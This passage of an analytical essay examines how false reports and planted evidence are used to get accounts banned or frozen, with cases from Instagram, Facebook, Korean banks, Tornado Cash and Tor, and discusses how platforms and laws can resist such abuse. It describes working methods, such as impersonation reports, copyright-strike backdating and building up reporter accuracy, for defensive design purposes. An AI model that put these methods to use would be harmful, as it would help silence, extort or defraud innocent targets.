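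The platform also has to allow for campaigns it cannot see. Suppose attackers target one post in every 100,000, guilty or innocent, and a targeted post always receives five reports. Five honest viewers would all report an innocent post only about three times in ten million, so when an innocent post receives five reports, a campaign is by far the more likely cause. Allowing for campaigns lowers the probability that a post with five reports is guilty from 96% to 43%.

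| Origin of the five reports | Odds multiplied by | Chance the post breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent users, the only viewers | 248,832 | 96% |
| Same, but campaigns hit 1 post in 100,000 | about 7,500 | 43% |
| One sincere person with five accounts | 12 | 0.12% |
| One person who reports regardless of guilt | 1 | 0.01% |
| Five independent users out of 20 viewers | 0.58 | 0.006% |

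Requiring ten reports from ten viewers does not fix this. Attackers can send ten reports as easily as five, while ten honest viewers would all report a real violation only about 0.6% of the time. On the same assumptions about campaigns, the probability of a real violation after ten reports out of ten is under 6%.

### A network in Pakistan

On 31 August 2020 Facebook suspended 103 pages, 78 groups, 453 Facebook accounts and 107 Instagram accounts, which it attributed to individuals in Pakistan. Three days earlier it had shared part of the network with the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network's members used reports against people they saw as critics of Islam or of the Pakistani state and military, and against members of the Ahmadi religious minority.

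Small private groups, one with only three members, appear to have chosen the targets. Their administrators then posted lists of as many as 80 profiles in larger public groups, with links that opened Facebook's reporting form for each profile. Some posts asked followers to report many parts of the same account, and a video showed how to open many links quickly. One group told its members to keep at least two fake accounts, report only from those, and write "Done" after each link. The reports often accused the target of hate speech or of being a fake account. Ordinary members seem to have been unpaid and to have acted out of patriotism and religious duty.

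Some members used Auto Reporter, a Chrome extension with more than 2,000 users. It reported a list of accounts one by one and paused for a minute after every ten, presumably to avoid Facebook's attention. Its developer wrote that people should not use it maliciously, but he also advertised it as a tool against accounts he considered anti-Islamic or anti-Pakistani.

The network boasted of its successes, and the Stanford researchers identified 208 accounts that it had reported and that were no longer online, but they could not tell whether the reports were the cause. Many of these accounts had deliberately insulting names that broke Facebook's rules, so Facebook might have removed them anyway, and removing them would not have been a false stop. Other targets were still online, including the accounts of Mohammad Jibran Nasir, a well-known human rights activist, and of an Ahmadi association.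 The 208 accounts can't be used to calculate a success rate without knowing how many reported accounts stayed up.

Facebook suspended the network for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. This rule let Facebook act without deciding whether each report was true. It suits a campaign whose members all use fake accounts, but would be harder to use against people who report from their own accounts and believe what they say. The suspension did not end the practice. By early 2021 Kayser-Bril was following a group in Pakistan, perhaps a different one, that offered a reporting extension for $10 and updated its list of targets about twice a month. He counted some 400 targets in forty countries, including journalists, feminists, atheists and Ahmadis.

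### Selling the ban and the way back

By 2021, a person with a grudge could pay to get an Instagram account banned, without needing a movement behind them. Vice reported that a seller calling himself War offered the service on an underground forum for $60, while a competitor charged between €5 and €30 depending on the number of followers. Vice also spoke to a victim whose account was taken down after somebody reported it for suicide or self-harm, a category meant to protect people at risk.

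War said he needed only one report. He took an already verified Instagram account, changed its name, photo and description to match the target's, and then reported the target for impersonating him. This method explains why both listings required the target's profile photo to show a human face, which would make little sense if only the number of reports mattered.

Right after being banned, some victims received an offer to restore their accounts. One message asked for $3,500 to $4,000, with a refundable deposit of $1,500. The victim who showed Vice this message noticed that the account that sent it and the two accounts behind the attack all followed each other, which suggests but doesn't prove that they were working together. Instagram said it was investigating the ban services and encouraged users to report them.

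The seller known as OBN, whom ProPublica investigated, openly offered both services. Jealous friends, former partners and business rivals hired him to remove accounts, and he then often offered to restore them for up to $5,000. Kay Jenkins, a Miami estate agent and model, learned by chance that an acquaintance had asked him to take down her account, apparently because the acquaintance's boyfriend had danced with her. After further bans, Jenkins paid OBN $5,000, and the account came back briefly. She then paid $4,000 twice to a man she took for an Instagram employee, who was OBN under another name. ProPublica traced the man's messages to a phone in Las Vegas and found that his cryptocurrency wallet was one that OBN used.

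More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers between them, told ProPublica that they had lost accounts shortly after OBN threatened to report them. Meta acknowledged that he had sometimes succeeded briefly by abusing its systems, but maintained that he more often deceived people by claiming powers he did not have. Both could be true, since a seller who threatens many accounts can take credit for whichever ones are taken down. OBN also boasted of bribing Meta workers, but ProPublica could not identify any who had taken his money.

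Meta's lawsuit against Idriss Qibaa of Las Vegas and his company, Unlocked4Life, provides the most precise evidence of how few reports a seller of account bans needs. *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Idriss Qibaa, et al* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the allegations. On 14 November 2023, Meta received a false report about an Instagram account and disabled the account the same day, then restored it a day later. On 25 April 2024, a false report took down a second account, which Meta restored within hours. Meta attributed each ban to a single request. Qibaa's business posted about both bans as advertisements. Before the second ban, Meta had sent him a cease-and-desist letter and disabled all of his accounts it knew of, but he could still get a report through what the court calls Meta's "external reporting channel".

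Qibaa also charged to restore banned accounts, and for $750 a year he sold "protection" that supposedly put the customer on a list of accounts to leave alone. According to Court Watch's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*, he boasted on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts. No court has tested that figure.

Qibaa never answered Meta's lawsuit, so the court treated the factual allegations about his liability as true. In 2025 a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment against him for violating California's computer fraud law and breaching Instagram's terms, which expressly forbid "fraudulent or groundless reports or appeals". By then Qibaa was in custody in a criminal case. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Nevada reported in *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison For Extorting,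 Stalking* (2025) that he pleaded guilty to extortion, money laundering, stalking and threats to injure and kill. The judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $75,000 fine and $200,000 in restitution. None of those charges was for filing a false report, so a seller who never threatened anyone's life might have faced only the civil suit.

### Wrongful bans without a known complainant

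In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook. More than 500 contacted the BBC, many after Meta accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former teacher it calls Ryan. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. Instagram later apologised and restored the account, but banned it again within hours of the BBC asking Meta about it.

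The users blamed Meta's automated moderation. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook groups but denied any wider one, and it repeatedly refused to comment on what its users described. Nothing in the BBC's account suggests abusive reports, so these bans are best treated as errors in Meta's own enforcement. A remedy aimed at dishonest complainants would probably not have helped Ryan. Errors on this scale also help ban sellers, who can claim a random wrongful ban as their own work and then offer to undo it. Ryan's appeal is also a reason for caution about the 3% in the earlier calculation, because a second reviewer who tends to repeat the first one's mistakes will catch fewer errors than an independent reviewer would.

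### Strikes held for ransom

Meta openly bases suspensions on the number of successful copyright claims. It calls each one a "strike" and automatically suspends accounts that accumulate enough of them, even if they all come from one claimant.

In September 2026 the BBC reported that extortionists were using this rule against Instagram creators. PetaPixel's *Scammers Are Extorting Instagram Users With Bogus Copyright Strikes* (2026) describes Olly, who runs a page of historical photographs called Lost in Time History and says his pictures are in the public domain or used with permission. After several claims arrived at once from the same email address, Instagram temporarily took down his account, and somebody asked him to discuss the matter on Telegram, a messaging app. Appeals took weeks and had already cost him thousands in lost income, so he paid $50 in cryptocurrency. The account came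 back, but new strikes followed immediately, and Instagram eventually stopped paying him for his posts. According to Digital Trends' *Instagram scammers are holding creators’ accounts hostage with copyright strikes*, the BBC saw another demand for $900 to withdraw a single strike.

These extortionists can withdraw the copyright claims they file, a power OBN lacked. Someone who sells the restoration of an account banned for impersonation has to persuade Meta to reverse its decision, and may be lying about being able to do so. In India, an educator named Mohammed Nawaz Shaikh paid 55,000 rupees, several hundred dollars, to somebody who had filed strikes against him. The claimants then sent Meta retraction forms, and Meta restored his content. Weeks later a second wave of strikes suspended the account again, and he paid another 60,000 rupees. The first retraction had shown that paying worked,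 which gave the attackers good reason to return.

The Indian Express' *How cybercriminals are exploiting a Meta copyright loophole* (2026) describes the alleged method from court filings by Shaikh and other creators. The attacker posts an unrelated video on an obscure Facebook page. When a creator publishes a new video on Instagram, the attacker downloads it and uses Facebook's "Edit Post" function to replace the old video with it. The post keeps its original date, so Rights Manager, Meta's tool for copyright owners, identifies the attacker as the earlier publisher and issues a strike against the creator. This is the backdating trick from the previous section, except that Facebook itself displays the misleading date. Comparing the upload times of the video files instead of the post dates would presumably expose it.

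Pushkar Raj Thakur, a finance educator, told the Delhi High Court that fraudsters had struck 36 of his videos. Another creator, Nitin Joshi, compiled complaints from 40 people and published a video about the scheme, but a copyright complaint got that video blocked too the next morning. Outlook Business' *Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta Over Copyright Extortion Plea* reports that Meta's lawyers blame misuse by outsiders, not a flaw in the system. One lawyer conceded that the automated tools were "not a perfect mechanism" but said that only five to seven cases had come to court, and that the victims had not used the official complaints procedure. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the problem, because most people who can end a suspension by paying $50 will not hire a lawyer. The creators also dispute that the complaints procedure works, alleging that it produces template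 replies with no meaningful human review.

Business Standard's *Meta Platforms' Instagram 'copyright abuse' in legal crosshairs* reports that Joshi wants a person to check each case before any permanent action on a copyright complaint. The court scheduled a further hearing for 21 September 2026. It has intervened for individuals in other cases. It recorded Meta's assurance that Thakur's videos would stay up until the next hearing, and in July it ordered Meta to hand over subscriber details and internet address logs for anonymous complainants, according to Truță's *Instagram creators hit by ransom demands* (2026). Meta has acknowledged in court that 13 strikes against one user were fraudulent, according to Malwarebytes' *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026). Meta told the BBC that it had restored the affected content and added protections to those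 accounts. Neither step changes how strikes add up for other users.

Counting complainants instead of complaints would be a simple improvement. By the arithmetic above, a dozen strikes from one email address deserve no more weight than one strike, because they all come from the same person. This would have weakened the attack on Olly, but only until the extortionist opened more email accounts.

### Weighting the reporters

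A better rule would weight each reporter by past accuracy, so that new accounts count for little. Reviewers would check a random sample of the posts each user sees, including posts that nobody reported. The user's weight is the share of rule-breaking posts they reported divided by the share of innocent posts they reported, and it replaces the 12 in the earlier calculation. When several people report a post, the platform multiplies the prior odds by all their weights and adjusts for viewers who didn't report it. It can send the post to a reviewer when the resulting probability exceeds a threshold, and remove it automatically only at a much higher one.

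New users need a starting value. The platform can give everyone an imaginary record of 20 rule-breaking posts seen and 2 reported, and 100 innocent posts seen and 10 reported. Both shares are 10%, so the weight is 1. A hundred new accounts together then have no effect, so a seller gains nothing by opening them for a single attack. An honest user might have reported 24 of the 40 real violations they saw and 50 of the 1,000 innocent posts. With the imaginary record added, the shares are 26 out of 60 and 60 out of 1,100, and the weight is about 7.9. Five independent reporters like this raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 76%. With longer records, they would approach the 96% that the calculation gives without the imaginary record.

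A patient attacker can earn more weight than the honest user. He runs five accounts that each correctly report 24 obvious spam posts and never report an innocent one. Their shares are 26 out of 60 and 10 out of 1,100, so each account has a weight of almost 48. When he uses them against a critic, three accounts raise the probability of guilt to about 92%, and all five raise it above 99.9%. The method gives more weight to accurate accounts, but accuracy is easy to build up on obvious spam and doesn't show what an account will do when its owner has a reason to lie.

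The usual answer is to look for accounts that act together. If the platform finds that the five accounts tend to report the same targets within minutes of each other, it can treat them as one reporter and count only the largest weight. The probability then drops to about 0.5%. But accounts that have never acted together before leave no such pattern, and honest people often act together too. Members of a support group may all report the same threatening message on the same evening because one of them shared it. Merging accounts into one reporter protects innocent targets from coordinated false reports, but it also means missing a stop when many people have a real complaint.

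The records are also only as accurate as the decisions behind them. If the platform counts a report as accurate whenever it leads to a ban, the false report of November 2023 in the Qibaa case would have earned its sender credit until Meta restored the account the next day. Credit should therefore wait until the time for appeal has passed, and a reversal should count against everyone who reported. Even then, a false report stays recorded as accurate if the account's owner gives up on appealing. Someone who opens an account to report a person impersonating them has no record, so they start with a weight of 1, however strong their case.

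Weighting also does not help when a reviewer or a program acts on the content of a single report. War did not need many reporters or a good reporting record to remove an account for $60, because he had altered a verified profile to match his target's, which made the real owner look like the impostor.

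## Planted evidence: making an innocent target look guilty

War built his false evidence on an account he controlled, and a reviewer who looked up its history could have seen that the name and photo had just changed. Planted evidence is harder to detect because the attacker puts it on the target, so a reviewer who checks the target finds exactly what the complaint describes.

A false report with no planted evidence fails when someone checks it. Suppose somebody tells a web host that a bakery's website is offering stolen card numbers. An employee opens the site, sees cakes and opening hours, and dismisses the complaint. But if the attacker first pastes a list of stolen numbers into the bakery's public comments, the employee finds the list and takes the site down. The employee has applied the host's rule correctly, and a more thorough colleague would do the same with more confidence. They could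 avoid the mistake only by finding out who posted the list.

Planting also makes once-reliable evidence weaker. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of fraudsters' accounts receive money later reported as stolen, and that 0.01% of innocent accounts receive such money by accident. A reported deposit is then 9,000 times as likely on a fraudster's account as on an innocent one. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, an account with such a deposit has a 47% chance of being a fraudster's. If attackers then plant deposits on another four in every 10,000 innocent accounts, the ratio falls to 1,800 and the chance to 15%, although each case looks the same to the bank as before.

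### The Korean freeze, step by step

The South Korean freeze that cut Lee Hyun-mi off from all her money depends on a condition that a stranger can create. In KLRI's 2023 English text of the fraud-refund Act, Article 2 defines an "account exploited for fraud" to include one into which a victim's money has been transferred. The definition applies whether or not the holder knew about the money or wanted it.

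The attacker starts by depositing money into the target's account, which requires only the account number. Asia Business Daily describes how Mr. A received 1 million won from a stranger on a Friday night. Over the next three days the stranger sent him one won at a time with messages attached, such as a threat to go to the police on Monday. An account holder who spends the money risks an embezzlement charge, and one who contacts the sender may reveal personal details that lead to more threats. The proper course is to return the money through the bank, but the bank may be closed, as Lee found.

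Next, the sender reports that he was a victim of voice phishing, a fraud in which a caller tricks people into transferring money. Article 3 lets him apply to his own bank, which must pass the request on to the target's bank. Under Article 4, the target's bank must suspend the account at once if its records look suspicious, and they will show a real deposit. The sender is lying about why he paid, and nothing in the target's account can disprove his claim.

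The freeze also blocks all remote transactions in the holder's name, though the legal basis for this is less clear. In the 2023 English text, Article 13-2's ban on electronic transactions seems to apply to holders recently convicted of fraud or of handing over access to an account. The wider block that Asia Business Daily describes may rest on other rules, or the translation may be imprecise.

At this point the attacker can offer to withdraw the report for money, or say nothing and leave the account frozen. Documents that help the holder object under Article 7 include proof of having no connection with the sender, which is hard to produce about a stranger. If the bank accepts the objection, the same article requires it to notify the supposed victim. Under Article 8, the freeze then stays for two months after that notice unless the holder's explanation is good enough by itself, so the attacker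 can prolong it by doing nothing. If nobody objects, the attacker may even recover his deposit, because Articles 9 and 10 cancel the holder's claim to the disputed sum two months after a public announcement and return the money to the supposed victim.

### When the complaint is true

An attacker can get a target's account frozen by sending stolen money to it, without lying to the bank. Bang reported in *The One Who Flies Above the Runner* that in 2022 police in Incheon arrested a gang that worked with phishing groups abroad. The phishing took about 2 billion won from some 300 people. The gang sent small parts of it to accounts belonging to the operators of more than 350 illegal gambling sites, and the banks froze accounts that could hold hundreds of millions of won over deposits of a few thousand. The gang had put the name of a Telegram account in the sender field so the operators knew whom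 to contact. The operators paid between 1 million and about 20 million won each to have the freezes lifted, over 800 million won in total, or roughly 2.3 million per site.

In this version the person whose money arrived in the account really was a victim of phishing, and the account fitted the definition in Article 2. An honest complainant and a diligent bank would not have prevented the freeze. The operators were hardly innocent, but they had not taken part in the phishing that led the banks to freeze their accounts. They were good targets because they could not go to the police or explain their income in an objection. If the gang sent 5,000 won to each account and collected 2.3 million won from each operator who paid, it would have covered its deposits even if only one operator in 460 had paid.

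Shopkeepers and other self-employed people have suffered the same attack. According to Asia Economy's *Stopping Voice Phishing Using Bank Account Threats and Easy Remittance Abuse*, paying the extortionist does not lift the freeze in such cases, and the account holder struggles to reach the phishing victim whose report caused it. The gambling operators may have fared better. A police official told Bang that phishing victims, who did not know how the gang was using them, had contacted the banks to release the accounts. The extortionist therefore needs the phishing victim's help to get the freeze lifted, though he can collect the payment without it.

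In February 2023 the government announced a remedy that would let a bank freeze only the disputed sum once it had decided that the account was not used to obtain the proceeds of fraud (Asia Economy, *Relief for Victims of New 'Account Threat' Scam*). An attacker could then block only a few thousand won instead of a shop's whole balance. The amended Act, which included a relief procedure for these cases, came into force on 28 August 2024 (Asia Economy, *Voice Phishing Damage from Easy Remittance Abuse to Be Blocked Faster*). The problem continued, and the regulator gave the same kind of blackmail as its reason for setting review deadlines in May 2026.

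Nobody knows how often the attack happens. Figures that the Financial Supervisory Service gave to a member of parliament show 27,652 suspended accounts in 2023 and 32,409 in 2024, but these include suspensions that stopped real fraud. Asia Economy (2025) reports different figures from the same regulator, with 42,764 suspension requests at eight banks in 2023 and 49,012 in 2024. Some requests may not have led to a freeze, which could explain part of the gap. The regulator had also extended suspensions to investment scams.

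The five largest banks froze 72,128 accounts in the first five months of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier (Lee, 2026, *KB Kookmin Bank, Shinhan Bank and Peers See Fraud-Linked Account Freezes*). Industry officials blamed new types of fraud, such as investment scams. More fraud, a broader rule and more abuse would all raise these totals, so the growth does not measure how common planted deposits are. Abusive suspensions in 2024 would number 324 if they were 1% of the total and more than 3,200 if they were 10%, and the published totals are compatible with either.

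### Coins from a sanctioned service

The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet cannot refuse a payment either. A wallet's address works like a public account number to which anyone can send coins. The US government put sanctions on Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 (Willkie, 2022). This "mixer" pools many users' coins so that outsiders cannot tell whose coins come out. Within days, somebody used it to send 0.1 ether, then worth about $200, to each of several hundred strangers. BlockTempo's *Over 600 addresses received 0.1 ETH from Tornado Cash* (2022) cites a count by the security company PeckShield and names the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal among the recipients. They also included the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

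Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, posted on 13 August 2022 that the lending service Aave had blocked him because of such a payment, as ForkLog's *Aave blocks Justin Sun's wallet amid Tornado Cash sanctions* (2022) reported. The block was automatic, and the website displayed a message that his address was associated with blocked activity, according to CriptoNoticias' *Aplicaciones descentralizadas bloquean a receptores transferencias Tornado Cash*. Aave had begun screening wallets the day before, and Uniswap in October 2021, according to a software developer's list reproduced in Bitcoinist's *Justin Sun blocked from this Ethereum DeFi protocol* (2022).

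The filter checked for a link between the wallet and a sanctioned address, and it counted receiving coins as a link. The sender could create that link without any action by the wallet's owner, and could do it anonymously because mixers are designed to hide the origin of a payment.

Kitco's *Tornado Cash saga escalates as popular influencers get banned* (2022) said the sanctions required the blocks. That seems too strong, because the developer's list includes two services, Yearn and Curve, that had never introduced screening. Ropes & Gray's *OFAC issues FAQs to clarify Tornado Cash sanctions* summarises the US sanctions office's clarification of September 2022. The ban technically covered unsolicited coins, and recipients had to report them and might need a licence to use them, but the office would not prioritise pursuing people who reported late. The planted coins therefore created a legal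 duty for Americans who had done nothing, and could also get them blocked from a website. A cautious service had some reason to block such wallets until the office clarified its position.

Aave soon began unblocking the affected wallets. Anthony Sassano, a well-known commentator on the Ethereum network, said he had never asked Aave to unblock him and had only posted about the problem. The mistake was obvious because it hit six hundred victims at once, many of them famous. If someone had sent the same coins to a single obscure wallet, Aave would have had much less reason to review the block.

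### Forged traffic and honest complaints

In autumn 2024 an attacker used other people's security systems to generate complaints about Tor, a network that lets people browse anonymously. Volunteers run Tor's relays, the computers that pass users' traffic along so that websites can't tell where it came from. Many volunteers rent these computers from hosting companies such as Hetzner and OVH. According to the Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the hosts began receiving complaints on 20 October that relays and other Tor servers were scanning strangers' computers for a way in.

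Every packet of internet traffic carries a return address, which the sender can forge, much like the one on an envelope. The attacker put the addresses of Tor relays on packets that request a connection, then sent them to machines that were likely to complain. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024), the targets included honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers, and networks whose intrusion detectors send complaints, some of them automatically. The detectors saw a relay's address on a suspicious packet and reported it to the relay's host, although the relay had not sent the packet.

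The detectors identified an attacker by the return address, which the attacker could forge, and the hosts acted on complaints, which the detectors sent in good faith. A few forged connection attempts could be enough. In the tor-relays mailing list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, one participant described a complaint that Hetzner had forwarded over nine forged attempts in two days. Much of the reporting also came from a single security site, so the hosts often received many complaints from the same mistaken source.

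Unlike the Korean banks, the hosts could have found the truth by checking the target, because the suspicious packets had never left the relays and a host can examine the traffic that leaves its own network. A relay operator who checked found that most of the accused relays had no traffic of the reported type. The Tor Project complained that some of those involved had refused to investigate, which made the attack worse. The evidence was planted in the complainants' records, not on the relays it implicated, so this case falls between planted evidence and a lie that nobody checked.

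The damage was modest. OCCRP's *Unknown hackers crashed the darknet during the US election* reports that some users lost access and that the Tor Project estimates 50 to 150 of its thousands of relays went offline temporarily. The Tor Project says users noticed nothing. Investigators found the origin of the forged packets and had it shut down on 7 November, but operators were still trying to get their accounts back afterwards. The attackers claimed to be punishing distributors of child abuse images. Andrew Morris of GreyNoise, the security firm that helped trace them, doubted this and suspected a connection with the US election on 5 November. Steven Murdoch, a security professor at University College London, saw no significant motive there.

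### Who can create the condition?

These attacks succeed when an outsider can easily produce the triggering condition without the target's cooperation. A designer can check any stop trigger for this weakness before anyone abuses it. This includes triggers that halt an AI agent when it reads certain words on a web page. The last row of the table, on a certificate's private key, is a contrasting case explained below.

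| Stop | Condition | Who can create it | Cost per target | What a check of the target finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean freeze, sender lies | Deposit and a fraud report | Anyone with the account number | The deposit, perhaps refunded | A real deposit |
| Korean freeze, stolen money | Deposit and a fraud report | Phishing gang | A few thousand won | Money that really is stolen |
| Wallet block | Coins from the mixer | Anyone with the wallet's address | 0.1 ether | Coins that really came from the mixer |
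| Tor complaints | Packets with the relay's address | Someone whose server can forge addresses | A few packets once the server is running | No such traffic |
| Certificate revocation | Signature made with the private key | Whoever holds the key | Obtaining the key | A key that someone else holds |

Evidence is harder to plant if reviewers look for something the target did, because an outsider can send money to an account but cannot easily spend it. A person who lends an account to fraudsters usually passes the money on, whereas Mr. A left it alone. Korea's regulator has moved in this direction. Asia Business Daily reports that banks now use a simpler review when the deposit is small, the account has no earlier suspension, and the other transactions are clearly living expenses. An attacker has little influence over the target's living expenses but can affect the suspension record. If a freeze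 that the bank later lifted still counts as an earlier suspension, one attack would rule out the simpler review next time.

The same change would work less well for the wallets. Launderers also collect their proceeds by receiving coins from a mixer, so a filter that ignored incoming payments would miss the people it was meant to stop. The service could block only wallets that had received, say, 10 ether or more from a mixer. Planting evidence on the 600 recipients would then have cost the sender 6,000 ether instead of 60. But a launderer could evade the filter by splitting 10 ether into payments of 0.1 to a hundred wallets.

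Network traffic has a much easier fix. To complete an ordinary connection, the sender must repeat back a random number that the other computer sends to the return address. A forger never sees that number, because it goes to the real relay. A detector that reported only completed connections would have ignored the forged packets but still reported a relay that was really trying passwords. It would miss genuine scans that stop at the opening packet, although these do less harm.

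### A condition that proves itself

Some triggers are almost impossible to set off falsely. A website identifies itself to browsers with a certificate and a matching private key, a long secret number that only the site's owner should have. Suppose the company that issued the certificate will revoke it for anyone who proves they have the key. The company sends the complainant a new message to sign with the key, and it can check the signature without seeing the key.

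An outsider who passes this test must have obtained the key and could impersonate the website, so the certificate is unsafe whatever the outsider's motive. Even if a competitor stole the key to shut the site down, the complaint would be true, and the company wouldn't need to judge the competitor's honesty. An owner who makes the request is only stopping their own certificate.

This protection works only if the key has stayed with the owner. Suppose a certificate reseller generates its customers' keys and keeps copies. In a quarrel with the issuing company, it could hand over every customer's key, and the company would be right to revoke all the certificates. Visitors to thousands of sites might then see security warnings until the owners installed replacements. The reseller would have created the danger that it reported. Anyone who has ever had a copy of a site's key could therefore stop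 the site, and the owner may not know who they are.

The method also covers very little wrongdoing. It detects a leaked key, but a fraudster who guards the key to a fake bank's website will never trigger it. People who lose money to such a site have no secret that proves the fraud, only a story and a transaction record, and an attacker can imitate both. Most complaint systems have to accept such evidence, since a trigger that only the key's owner could pull would miss nearly every fraud.

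Such systems can still record who created the condition. Since 4 August 2026, Korean banks, telephone companies and investigators have been allowed to pool account numbers and transaction histories linked to suspected phishing without the customers' consent, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026). Pooled records could show that the same person claims to have been tricked into paying ten unconnected strangers. They could also spread suspicion of an innocent account from one bank to the rest. The records would help most against someone like Mr. A's stranger if he had made the deposit from his own bank account, because it would carry his name. Tracing the deposits would have led the gambling operators' banks to a phishing victim's name, and the wallets' owners only to the mixer.

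## Making a false report cost something

Tracing a false report to its sender deters further false reports only if the sender then loses something. Let p be the chance that a report gets an attacker what he wants, G the value of that result to him, c the money and effort the report takes, q the chance that he is penalised for it, and L the size of the penalty. He can weigh these beforehand, and an abusive report is worth making to him when p × G is greater than c + q × L.

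Suppose an extortionist gets Instagram accounts banned and then sells them back, and 30% of his reports end in a payment (p = 0.3). Malwarebytes' *“Log-out king” Instagram scammer gets accounts taken down* (2023) puts the lower end of the restoration fee at $3,500 (G), and one seller charged $60 for a ban (c). For the penalty (L), we can use the $25,000 that Christopher Brady agreed to pay to settle YouTube's lawsuit over false copyright notices, according to EFF (2019). The extortionist's expected gain is $1,050, or $990 after the $60 cost. That is 3.96% of $25,000, so the penalty deters him only if his chance of paying it is above about 4%.

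Some attackers are paid twice over the same account. Tiara Johnson, a former adult performer who lost an account with more than 2.8 million followers, filed screenshots in court in which the ban seller OBN said someone had paid him $3,000 to remove her. She paid him another $3,000 to reverse the ban, but according to ProPublica the account stayed down. The chance of a penalty would have to exceed 7% to outweigh two payments of $3,000.

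A single penalty also tends to cover many reports. Brady admitted sending dozens of false notices. If he sent 36, the $25,000 comes to $694 per notice. That is less than the $990 in the example, so the extortionist would profit even if he were certain to pay. YouTube sued only after two Minecraft creators, one with 462,000 subscribers, had complained on Twitter. Tubefilter, a news site about online video, reports that Brady had used at least 15 identities.

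The real chance of a penalty is probably far below 4%. YouTube's figures for 2025 imply more than 160,000 abusive attempts through its public webform. If ten of them a year led to a penalty, the chance would be about 0.006%, and the penalty would have to reach $15.8 million to deter the extortionist. Many attempts have lower stakes, so a smaller penalty would deter them, but no realistic fine makes up for a chance that low.

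### Gains that are not money

The calculation also works for attackers who want silence, revenge or a competitor's lost sales, if G is the most they would pay for the result. Whoever ordered Johnson's ban valued it at $3,000 or more. Kristian Murphy, a music manager whom OBN threatened, told ProPublica that his account earned $15,000 to $20,000 a month. A rival who won a tenth of that business would gain $1,500 to $2,000 for every month the account stayed down. A politician may be willing to pay much more to make an investigation disappear before an election. If the other numbers stay the same, a false report is worth filing once G passes about $83,500, even if a $25,000 fine is certain.

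Restoring what was taken down does not always remove these gains. The extortionist's customers stop paying if accounts come back on their own, but an article restored the week after the vote is too late for the people who would have read it before voting.

People acting out of anger may not think about the penalty for a false report, so a larger fine may not deter them. After the game company Bungie had a fan's eight-year-old video removed from YouTube, the fan, Minor, posed as a Bungie employee and sent 96 false notices against other fans' videos. He later said he had been "oblivious" to the damage, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024).

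### The penalty for a false copyright notice

Section 512(f) of American copyright law was written to penalize false reports. It makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing liable for the resulting damage, including legal costs. How much it deters false reports depends on how courts interpret "knowingly".

The leading interpretation comes from *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America Inc* (2004), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Michael Rossi ran a website that advertised "Full Length Downloadable Movies" beside graphics for well-known films. An employee of the film studios' trade association looked at the site, and the association sent notices without trying to download anything. Rossi argued that one attempt would have shown there was nothing to download. The court held that the sender of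 a notice needs only a sincere belief and is not liable for an honest mistake, "even if the copyright owner acted unreasonably". It reasoned that Congress could easily have required reasonable belief, as it had in other laws, and that section 512(f) punishes only knowing falsehood.

The Ninth Circuit tightened the rule a little in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015). Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. An assistant at Universal included it in a notice listing more than 200 videos, following guidelines that did not mention fair use. Fair use is the right to use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting or teaching. The court ruled that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice and is liable for ignoring it. But if the sender considers it and sincerely reaches the wrong answer, judges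 will not second-guess that belief.

The court also counted wilful blindness as knowledge, provided the sender thought it highly probable that the use was fair and deliberately avoided finding out. Lenz had no evidence that Universal thought fair use highly probable. One judge would have gone further and held that a sender who knows he has not considered fair use knows that he has no basis for his claim. That reading would have decided the case for Lenz, since Universal admitted that it had not told its staff to consider fair use. The parties eventually settled confidentially.

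Since then, a little preparation has been enough to protect a sender. In *Shaffer v. Kavarnos*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, one YouTuber sued another over twelve notices, some of which complained of bullying as well as copying. The defendant said on video that she would act against anyone who used any amount of her footage, but she said this a year after sending the notices, and her browser history showed that she had read about fair use before sending them. After a trial in July 2025, the judge found that the evidence fell "just short".

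A 2026 ruling in Massachusetts reached a similar result. A public-access television station had sent three notices against Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who posted excerpts from its recordings of city meetings. YouTube disabled the whole channel days before a local election. The station's employee had read about fair use and watched a short video on it, and the court accepted his belief as sincere without requiring his analysis to be reasonable. EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) argues that this makes the duty to consider fair use a formality. EFF represents the channel and plans to appeal, so its account is partisan. Still, the case shows how easily a sender with a political motive can also have a sincere belief about copyright.

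One argument for the lenient rule is that it protects people who make honest mistakes. A photographer without a lawyer may misjudge fair use, and a penalty for unreasonable mistakes would fall on her as well as on the television station. The rule doesn't protect forgers. Minor knew that he did not work for Bungie, and a man who copies an article and backdates the copy knows he didn't write it. Section 512(f) covers both of them, but it can only be enforced if someone can find them. The law therefore misses most abuse, because senders who use their real names can usually claim sincerity, and outright liars seldom give real names.

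### What courts have awarded

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, calls section 512(f) a complete failure. In 2021, he knew of no perjury prosecution over a false notice in the previous 23 years. The table lists cases from his posts, along with YouTube's settlement and a lawsuit by Google. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant never responds.

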